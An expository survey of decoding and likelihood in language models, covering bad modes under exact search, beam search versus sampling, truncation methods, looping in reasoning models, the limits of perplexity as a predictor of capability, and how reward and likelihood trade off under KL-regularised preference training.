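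Requiring a minimum length of a quarter of the source sentence did not solve the problem, because many outputs were still far too short. But when the search had to match the reference's length, exact search reached a BLEU score of 37.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences. (This test covered only the 48 percent of sentences for which the search was fast enough.)

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) examined a translation model's most probable outputs, both overall and at fixed lengths. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable output overall was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. The most probable outputs of a given length were nearly always fluent and relevant if the length was sufficient, although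 the computation required for the search limited the study to 12 tokens.

### The model or the decision rule

Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model had a serious flaw. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) instead blamed the decision to search for the most probable translation. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and sampled 1,000 translations of each source sentence.

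The samples resembled human translations in length, vocabulary and word order more than beam search outputs did. They were also extremely varied. On German–English and English–German test sentences, the 1,000 samples covered only 7 to 9 percent of the total probability on average, and for more than half of the sentences they did not include the beam search output. For sentences whose samples included an empty output, it appeared on average 1.2 times in 1,000. Eikema and Aziz argue that a mode with so little probability is essentially arbitrary and provides little information about the model.

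A single random sample is still a poor translation. On METEOR, a word-matching metric, single samples averaged 22.4 over all test sets, while beam search averaged 28.6. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses multiple samples, reached 28.8 with only 30.

A competent translator would not return an empty translation once in 1,000 sentences, so a model that gives empty outputs a probability of 0.1 percent is overestimating them. But maximum-likelihood training barely penalizes this error, because moving 0.1 percent of the probability from real translations to the empty one raises the loss by only about 0.001 per sentence. Sampling then produces an empty output about once in 1,000 attempts, while exact search can produce one every time if the empty output is more probable than any single real translation.

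Yoshida and colleagues show that even a perfect model of its training data can have a bad mode. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and errors in the data replace a translation with one of 10 bad outputs with probability ε. A good translation remains the most probable if

(1 − ε) / 20 > ε / 10

which holds as long as ε is below 1/3. A scientific abstract might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, and then the limit is about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad example in a trillion would be more than enough to make a bad abstract the mode, because the good versions have to share their probability and the bad ones hardly do.

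If this explanation is right, the mode should be reliable when there is only one right answer. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) studied models that inflect single words, for example by putting a verb in the past tense. The empty string was almost never the mode, and greedy decoding often found the mode.

### Repetition in open-ended text

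A story or a web page can continue in far more ways than a sentence can be translated, so the mode should be even less useful there. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had OpenAI's GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They compared greedy decoding and beam search with several kinds of sampling:

- **Temperature** divides the model's raw token scores by t before converting them to probabilities. A t below 1 favors probable tokens.
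- **Top-k sampling** draws only from the k most probable tokens.
- **Nucleus sampling**, which the paper introduced, draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first three and divides their probabilities by 0.95 so that they add up to 1.

| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop | HUSE |
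|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, k = 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Greedy decoding ended in a loop (a phrase repeated at least three times) in almost three quarters of cases. Each repetition made the next more probable. Beam search already produced text much more probable than human writing, so a better search would not have helped. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text rarely stays highly predictable for long.

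Unrestricted sampling failed in the opposite way, by producing incoherent text. At each step, tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability. If these add up to 1 percent, a 200-token passage has only a 13 percent chance of avoiding them all. Top-k and nucleus sampling cut off this tail of improbable tokens. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved that removing tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is possible in real text.

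The last column, HUSE, incorporates human ratings. For each sampling method, 20 people judged how typical each of 200 passages seemed. A classifier then used these ratings and the model's probabilities to try to tell human from machine text, and HUSE is higher when the classifier makes more errors. A low score can therefore mean that the text was too predictable, even if readers liked it. Greedy decoding and beam search have no HUSE score, so the evidence against them here is their loops and unnaturally low perplexity.

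### Where quality stops rising with likelihood

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) measured how human ratings vary with likelihood. Crowd workers used a five-point scale to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations with very different likelihoods, all 30 tokens long so that length could not affect the result. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 (a perplexity of 6.9), then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap.

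One prompt was about a company that had changed its phone menu. A continuation with a log-probability of −229 was gibberish, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 repeated the prompt.

Fewer than 0.5 percent of the model's random samples were more probable than the turning point, so for nearly all of them, higher likelihood went with better ratings. In a larger comparison with more than 38,000 paired ratings, unrestricted sampling produced the lowest-quality text, so low-probability text is often bad too. Likelihood did not fully account for quality, however. When Zhang and colleagues paired continuations of equal likelihood, raters preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those from unrestricted sampling.

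The exact turning point is uncertain because it comes from only 100 texts and raters often disagreed. It probably also depends on the prompt, since the same cutoff would have removed almost half the samples for some prompts and almost none for others.

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard that adjusts to the prompt. It defines the information content of a text y, written I(y), as the text's negative log-likelihood under a model q.

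Their expected information hypothesis is that human-like text usually satisfies

H(q) − ε ≤ I(y) ≤ H(q) + ε

This resembles the definition of the typical set, but the theory behind that set does not strictly apply to language models. Each token depends on everything before it, unlike a coin toss, and a text can end at any point.

To test the hypothesis, Meister and colleagues estimated the entropy for each prompt by averaging I(y) over 100 samples, and set ε to one standard deviation of I(y). They generated stories and news summaries with several decoding methods, and five people rated each text from 0 to 7 on two qualities. For stories, the human-written text and the three best-rated outputs fell inside the interval significantly more often than random samples did. Texts inside it also had significantly higher average ratings than those outside. The worst-rated stories were mostly too probable.

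Fewer than 5 percent of the rated texts were less probable than the hypothesis allows, so the evidence covers mainly one side of the interval. Being near the entropy also doesn't guarantee quality. Random samples are near it by definition, but Zhang and colleagues' raters liked them least.

### Tasks where probable outputs are better

In translation, a moderate search for probable text helps. *Beyond Decoder-only* (*Beyond Decoder-only* (2025)) is one recent test with large language models.

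One study found that beam search with k = 5 consistently gave better translations than sampling but was slower. According to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), beams of about 3 to 5 typically improve on greedy decoding, but quality falls once the beam exceeds a certain size. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) reports that methods that seek probable text generally work better on tasks with a narrow range of good answers, while sampling works better on open-ended tasks.

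Developers can also train a model so that its likelihood follows quality more closely. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) used about 2,000 English sentences, with 16 sampled translations each, to train a model to maximize the correlation between its log-probabilities and the translations' CometKiwi scores. With beam search, a 7-billion-parameter English–German model trained this way scored 93.6 on xCOMET, compared with 91.7 for the standard fine-tuned version. CometKiwi and xCOMET are related metrics, so part of this gain could be metric interference, but human evaluation also found an improvement. The calibrated likelihood predicted professional MQM ratings about as well as CometKiwi or better. It may not work as well for ranking translation systems, a task on which UvA-MT's calibrated likelihood did poorly at WMT25.

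In mathematical reasoning, researchers have tried raising the probability of a whole response to a power:

P_α(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α

An α above 1 favors probable responses. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) stresses that this differs from a low temperature, which adjusts one token at a time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a text starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. The two texts that start with A have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and the two that start with B have 0.25 each. With α = 2, the chance of starting with A rises to 0.58 because A leads to the most probable text, but it stays at 0.5 at any temperature.

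Zhang and colleagues tried this on open-ended text, with a cutoff to avoid the likelihood trap, and it did worse than ordinary token-by-token methods. On reasoning problems, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reported results about as good as reinforcement learning's, without any training. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that the usual algorithms do not reach the intended distribution. A more faithful approximation gave only modest gains that varied by model, and it sometimes produced responses of abnormal length. Choosing the best of several samples worked as well or better. High likelihood is therefore useful evidence that a solution is correct, but probably weaker evidence than the early results suggested.

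### What truncation removes

Cutting off the tail also removes words that people would have used. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran five open models over 5,261 human-written texts and counted the tokens that each rule would have made impossible:

| Rule | Human tokens removed |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
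| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

The losses are mainly in words that carry meaning. In a separate test with GPT-2 models, top-k sampling with k = 10 removed 42.4 percent of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, compared with 12.0 percent of those in function words.

These figures do not mean that the models' probabilities are wrong. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps about 92 percent of the probability on average, so it would remove about 8 percent of human tokens even with a perfect model. A rule that removes only tokens below a fixed probability can remove fewer human tokens, and it keeps more options when many words are plausible. With the Falcon2 model, this rule removed 6.2 percent of human tokens and kept 39 candidates on average, while nucleus sampling removed 10.1 percent and kept 53.

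Nobody rated the text this alternative produced, so the study cannot show that keeping more human words makes the writing better. It does cite 300 earlier human ratings of open-ended text, in which beam search averaged 2.00 out of 5, the lowest of the methods tested, and human text averaged 3.26.

### Whether the failures persist after post-training

Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, has made these failures rarer. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on 1,000 instructions with LLaMA-7B, a base model, and found that the mode, or most probable output, was empty for 70.7 percent of them. The figure was 16 percent for Alpaca and 7.7 percent for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Some of the nonempty modes were also useless, such as copies of part of the prompt. Exact search required too much computation for the largest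 models even then, so these results don't show whether the modes of current models are any better.

*Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models still often become repetitive and dull in open-ended writing. Its remedy is to lower the probability of words that are common everywhere and raise the probability of words suggested by the context.

The clearest recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested open models on competition mathematics in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76 percent of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37 percent. Several ordinary instruction-tuned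 models rarely looped.

Small models trained on a larger model's output looped far more often than their teacher. In one case, the student looped 30 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the teacher. Pipis and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for bad modes. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70 percent of the time and restates an earlier fact 30 percent of the time. If the student cannot tell the correct step from four others, maximum-likelihood training gives each of the five a probability of 14 percent. Restating the fact still has a probability of 30 percent, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. A higher temperature mostly stops the looping, but the student's responses remain much longer than the teacher's because the correct step is still too improbable.

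Proprietary models can loop too, even with their default settings. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 long arithmetic problems and logic puzzles to provoke loops. With extended reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7 percent of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3 percent, compared with 62 percent for the worst open model. Neither proprietary model looped on two standard benchmarks of difficult questions. Post-training had not eliminated looping in these two models, which date from 2025, though newer models may loop less.

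## What held-out likelihood can and cannot say about a model

Held-out likelihood measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. It does not depend on the model's most probable output, which can be empty or repetitive. During pretraining, when developers have no human preferences to go by, they rely on held-out likelihood to choose between designs, settings and training data.

### What a perfect score guarantees

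Likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Suppose again that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.673 per toss. An overconfident forecast of 0.9 increases the loss to 0.984, and an overly cautious forecast of 0.5 increases it to 0.693.

The same holds for text. If P is the distribution of human text and Q is the model, the expected loss is

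−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the entropy of human text, which no model can change. The KL divergence is zero only if Q equals P, so a model with the lowest possible loss would write exactly as people do. The best possible BLEU or COMET score does not guarantee this. Likelihood is also hard to game as long as the test text is new to the model.

No real model reaches the minimum, however, and a model can come very close to it and still write badly.

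### Why bad outputs cost so little

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give an extreme example. They had image models in mind, but the argument works for text too. Take a good language model and a program that outputs random tokens. For each new document, use the good model with a probability of 1 percent and the random program with a probability of 99 percent. This mixture gives every text at least 1 percent of the probability that the good model gives it, so

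−log(0.01 × P_good(x) + 0.99 × P_noise(x)) ≤ −log P_good(x) + log 100

The natural log of 100 is about 4.6, so the loss on a 1,000-token document rises by less than 0.005 per token. That would raise a perplexity of 12 to at most 12.06, even though 99 percent of the documents the mixture writes are noise.

Good samples don't guarantee a good likelihood either. A program that recites memorized human documents produces perfect samples, but its loss on new text is infinite because it assigns that text zero probability. If 1 percent of its samples are instead drawn from a good model, the loss falls to within 4.6 nats of that model's, even though the other 99 percent are still recitations.

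The noisy mixture produces much better text when it continues a prompt. If the random program chooses evenly among 50,000 tokens and the good model gives each token of the prompt a probability of 0.05, the first token raises the probability that the mixture is using the good model from 1 to 96 percent, and the second raises it above 99.99 percent. Theis and colleagues make the same point about tasks such as filling in missing parts of an image, where the mixture works almost as well as the good model alone.

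Noise at every step is more damaging. If a model follows the good model 99 percent of the time and otherwise picks a random token, its loss rises by at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. Yet more than 99 percent of its 500-token answers will contain at least one random token, and no prompt can prevent this.

Likelihood is so tolerant of noise because the formula for the loss weights each text by how often people write it. Text that nobody writes has no weight, so giving it probability costs only what this takes away from human text. Failing to predict something that people do write is far more expensive. Suppose human translators use "contract" and "agreement" equally often in a certain place:

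| | "contract" | "agreement" | Nonsense | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translators | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Broad model | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.703 |
| Narrow model | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 3.454 |

The narrow model never writes a wrong word, but its loss is almost five times the broad model's. A reader would probably prefer it.

### Confidence and averaging

Likelihood depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyze a model that answers questions with two possible answers and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. If it is right in a share a of cases, its average loss is

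−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

Here are three such models:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Less accurate | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Overconfident model, recalibrated | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The second model has lower perplexity than the first, although it makes 50 percent more errors. Nearly all of the first model's loss comes from its mistakes, each of which has a loss of 4.6. With the same confidence, the first model would need 91 percent accuracy to match the second model's loss. Sampling answers from the models' probabilities would not justify the ranking either, because the first model would be right 89 percent of the time and the second about 75 percent.

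Overconfidence is a fault if someone uses the probabilities, for example to decide which answers to check, but it is easy to fix. Lowering the first model's confidence to 0.90 gives it the lowest loss of the three without changing any of its answers. A gap in perplexity can therefore come from poor calibration rather than a lack of knowledge.

The problem was worst on unfamiliar inputs. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint (a copy of its parameters) every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, the correlation between the checkpoints' log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so lower perplexity reliably meant higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest perplexities.

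Averaging over a long text can also hide an error. In the same paper, the researchers prove this for models that copy strings of zeros and ones. The proof covers transformers, the standard type of language model, if they encode token positions in one of the usual ways and always output the most probable token. Suppose such a model confidently copies opening stretches of any length from some infinite string. Flipping one bit in a very long stretch barely changes the model's probabilities, so it still outputs the original stretch, which is now wrong by one bit.

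That single error barely affects the average. If the model gives 999 bits a probability of 0.999 and the flipped bit a probability of 0.001, its loss is 0.008 per bit and its perplexity is 1.008. The two perplexities get closer as the string gets longer. Experiments with a small transformer and, less cleanly, with Google's Gemma 3 4B followed this pattern. The proof shows that every such model fails on some long strings, but not that these failures are common in ordinary text. Fang and other researchers have proposed calculating perplexity only on tokens that depend on distant context, which would reduce the effect of averaging.

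### The same loss, different results after fine-tuning

Developers rarely use a pretrained model as it is, so they also need to know how well it will respond to further training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, built models with almost identical losses to find out whether loss settles this. They generated artificial sentences from a known grammar, for which no model could have a loss below 3.196, and trained models to fill in hidden words. They then trained a simple classifier to identify grammatical categories from each model's internal representation of a sentence. The percentages are the classifier's accuracy on two such tasks:

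| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to hurt later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss and the worst results. It gives the right probabilities, but in a form from which the classifier can extract little about grammar. These cases are deliberately extreme, and models of real language don't get this close to the minimum. But Liu, Xie and colleagues also compared models they had not deliberately impaired, and on three artificial datasets, larger models beat smaller ones with nearly the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points.

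Their explanation is flatness, meaning that small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. It matters because fine-tuning changes the parameters. If it moves them a distance d from a point where pretraining has settled, the loss on the original kind of text rises by about

½ × h × d²

where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.00 and a curvature of 10, and another has a loss of 3.02 and a curvature of 4. If fine-tuning moves both by 0.1, their losses become 3.05 and 3.04, and the model that looked worse is now better.

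Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a reversal of this kind in the open 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B. A checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did better than one trained on 2.3 trillion on every benchmark they used. After both were fine-tuned on the same dialogue data, the later checkpoint scored up to 3 percent lower on following instructions and about 2 percent lower on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its results were about the same as those of a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens.

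To find the cause, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. As training continued, perplexity after adding noise fell at first, then rose once the damage grew faster than the model improved.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may be part of the cause. Developers usually lower it toward the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, link this practice to higher curvature and more forgetting during fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning with smaller steps preserved more of the model's abilities.

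Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the alternative of never lowering the rate. The results for their 8-billion-parameter models include the following, where each column gives the difference from the best result with a falling rate:

| Learning rate | Validation loss | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
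|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Constant, then falling to zero | +0.014 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Falling steadily to zero | 0.000 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| Falling along a cosine curve to zero | +0.008 | −2.3 | −0.1 |

The model with the constant rate had a perplexity about 14 percent above the lowest, but it had the best results after fine-tuning. Even before fine-tuning, it beat the lowest-loss model on benchmarks. Its advantage after fine-tuning was modest, though, and only 0.3 points for models with a billion parameters.

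In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with a method that explicitly seeks flat regions. When they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on computer code, the loss on the original kind of text rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for standard models that had learned the code equally well. The flatter models also forgot less than standard models that started from the same pretraining loss, so better pretraining alone does not explain the difference.

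### Factual accuracy

The facts in a text usually depend on a small share of its tokens, such as names, dates and numbers. Suppose 20 tokens in a 1,000-token article carry its main facts. If a model halves the probability it assigns to each of these tokens, its average loss rises by only 0.014 nats per token. The average still falls if the model's loss on each of the other 980 tokens drops by 0.02 nats.

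Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that a model with lower perplexity can be less accurate. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on Wikipedia articles with and without differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training to limit what a model can learn from any single example. The models then wrote articles on the same topics, and a program split these into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. On science topics, the privately trained model often had lower perplexity, but 53.6 percent of its claims were supported, compared with 56.1 percent for the ordinary model.

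Human annotators checked a smaller set of articles about AI. Among those the program had rated more accurate, the average correctness score was 0.43 with private training and 0.51 without. Among those it had rated less accurate, the two averages were almost equal. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private training spreads probability over more tokens, which can lower an overconfident model's loss while making it more likely to write a wrong name or date. Private training is unusual, so the study doesn't establish how often perplexity would mislead a developer comparing ordinary models.

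Researchers sometimes also use perplexity to check whether a model's output is fluent, by scoring it with a second model. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found this unreliable because repetition and sentence length distort the score. The share of distinct words in a text, which takes almost no computation, tracked fluency more closely.

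### When likelihood predicts performance

Despite these failures, likelihood is a good guide under one important condition, which is that the models being compared learned from the same data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that the loss on a benchmark follows the loss on general text along a curve:

L_benchmark ≈ K × (L_text − E₁)^γ + E₂

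E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on the data could reach on each kind of text, and K and γ are constants fitted to the results. The curve hardly moved when the model's size, optimizer settings or the amount of text it can process at once changed, or even when Mamba, a very different design, replaced the transformer. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially.

The benchmark loss here is the loss on the correct answer, which differs from accuracy. Mamba never did better than chance on one difficult science test, although its loss on the correct answers still followed the curve. The study also did not fine-tune the models first, so its results are compatible with those on fine-tuning, where learning rates mattered a great deal.

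Some later work extends the finding to accuracy. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares ways of stretching a limited supply of training text. Average accuracy on five benchmarks depended only on validation loss, following the same curve for all the methods and model sizes. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports a nearly linear relationship between benchmark loss and benchmark performance within the range of models it covers.

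Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this relationship the perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it to compare designs with little compute. They also warn that the loss of small models depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate. Only 7.9 percent of randomly chosen settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1 percent for a 134-million-parameter model. With 4 settings per model size, they could see no relationship between size and loss, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. A developer who tries only a few settings may therefore reject the better design.

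The correspondence is much weaker when the data changes. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) shows that choosing a different validation text can reverse which of two training collections looks better. A model trained on encyclopedias will predict encyclopedias well, regardless of its other abilities. Lourie and colleagues summarize that work as showing that as few as 39 percent of tasks improved predictably with scale. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) attributes part of the problem to treating every token as equally important, and proposes weighting tokens by their relevance to the ability in question.

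When models are trained on different objectives, perplexity can pick the better one less often than chance would. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model and compared them in pairs. The variant with the lower perplexity was better after fine-tuning in only 33 to 38 percent of pairs, depending on the task. Some variants had been trained to predict the next token and others to restore missing passages, so ordinary perplexity measured them all on a task that only some had been trained on. Perplexity on missing passages picked the better variant in 61 to 70 percent of pairs. Testing the variants directly on answering questions from retrieved documents, with a few examples in the prompt, did so in 70 to 77 percent.

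While developing a model with 80 billion parameters, the Russian technology company Yandex also found that loss on held-out text from the training data poorly predicted how models ranked on benchmarks (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). The company evaluated each pretraining experiment directly on factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and other abilities.

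## When likelihood and preference scores move in opposite directions

Alignment training takes a model chosen largely for its held-out likelihood and changes it to earn higher preference scores. During training, one score often rises while the other falls. This can be a mathematical consequence of the training or a sign that the model has been damaged. To tell which, a developer has to know whose text the likelihood is measured on and which model assigns the probabilities.

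### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

Likelihood and preference scores can diverge as soon as developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. The team trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the examples. After one epoch, the loss on held-out examples began to rise, which normally means that a model is memorizing its training data. Yet further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. The team therefore used the reward model's scores rather than the loss to choose the final fine-tuned version.

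Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern in *LIMA*, when they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. As training continued, perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but the quality of the model's own answers improved. ChatGPT, rather than people, graded that quality on a scale from 1 to 6. Zhou and colleagues picked their final checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth of 15 epochs, using 50 separate prompts. Crowd workers later judged its answers to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of comparisons.

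The two scores probably move in opposite directions because the loss depends on the probability of one particular reference answer, while raters see only what the model writes. A fine-tuned model can end up giving one of several good answers almost every time, like the narrow model that wrote "contract" and almost never "agreement". Its loss on the other good answers then rises, even if it writes fewer bad answers. The rise can still matter to users who ask for several different answers, because they will mostly get the same one.

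### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, one can calculate how far the scores should diverge. For a single prompt, let p be the original model's distribution over outputs and q the trained model's. The objective is the mean reward minus the KL penalty:

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

To find the best q, define

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β)

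Dividing by Z, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the first equation for the reward gives r(y) = β log [q*(y)/p(y)] + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*)

Training can't change the first term, and the KL divergence is smallest when q equals q*, so q* is the optimum. It multiplies each original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

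Suppose three outputs have original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the new weights are 0.6, 0.3 × e and 0.1 × e², or 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.15, gives the middle column below. The last column shows the results with a weaker penalty.

| | Original model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with reward 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
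| Output with reward 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Output with reward 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Mean reward | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| Perplexity on the original model's text | 2.45 | 3.21 | 7.47 |

Reward and perplexity rise together. The loss on text from the original model increases by

KL(p ‖ q*) = log Z − (mean reward under p) / β

With β = 1, this is 0.77 − 0.50 = 0.27. The difference is positive unless every output has the same reward, so higher perplexity on the original model's text shows only that training changed the model.

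Perplexity on other text can fall. If the held-out text came from experts who always wrote the third output, the loss on it would drop from 2.30 to 1.07 with β = 1. Preference training should therefore make human text less probable when it resembles the original model's average output, and more probable when it resembles outputs the reward model scores highly.

Losing likelihood can also make a model worse at other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lowered their models' scores on some public language benchmarks. To counter this, they added a term to the objective that rewarded the model for giving pretraining text a high probability. This did not greatly change how often people preferred the model's answers. The derivation also assumes that the reward is worth maximizing, which depends on the reward model's errors.

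### How reward trades off against the original model's likelihood

The same formula describes how probable the trained model's text is under the original model. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from its logarithm:

log q*(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Suppose someone samples N texts from q*. For large N, the average of −log q*(y) is close to the entropy H of q*, for the same reason that long runs of coin tosses usually fall in the typical set. Therefore

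average log p(y) + (average reward)/β ≈ log Z − H

The right-hand side is constant, so a collection of texts with a higher average reward must have a lower average log-probability under the original model. If β is 1, each extra point of average reward lowers the average log-probability by one nat per text. In the three-output example, the two averages are −1.39 and 1.06, which add up to about −0.32, the value of log Z − H.

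The chance that the sum differs from the constant by more than ε is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of −log q*(y). Both H and V must be finite, which Tan and colleagues prove for transformers. The proposition also requires the model to have reached the optimum. For any other model, it holds for the reward implied by the model's probabilities, β log [q(y)/p(y)] plus a constant. This implied reward may differ from the reward model's score.

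An experiment tested the prediction on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained by reinforcement learning to be helpful. For each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, 2,000 answers were sampled, and these answers were then resampled to form many large collections. Across the collections, average reward and average log-probability under the original model had a correlation of −0.93. In a simulation with 1,000 artificial texts, the correlation was −0.92.

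For individual answers, however, the relationship was positive, with a rank correlation of 0.38. A reversal of this kind between individuals and group averages is known as Simpson's paradox, and Tan and colleagues had predicted it. An invented case with two samplers shows how it can happen:

| | Less probable text | More probable text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler 1, log-probability | −60 | −20 | −40 |
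| Sampler 1, reward | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Sampler 2, log-probability | −70 | −30 | −50 |
| Sampler 2, reward | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Within each sampler, more probable text has higher reward, but the sampler that produces less probable text has the higher average reward. A developer could therefore reasonably use the original model's likelihood to choose between two answers from one sampler, but it could mislead them when they choose between samplers.

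The proposition explains less of the experiment than it seems to. With one fixed sampler, both averages settle near their expected values as N grows, leaving almost no room for a tradeoff between them. The correlation between averages over independent texts is also the same as the correlation for individual texts, which was positive. The strong negative correlation must therefore come mainly from differences among the 25 settings, each of which changes the distribution and its entropy.

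Length may contribute too. Each log-probability is a total for the whole text, so longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities, and a reward model that favors long answers would strengthen the correlation. No humans rated the answers, so "quality" here means the reward model's score.

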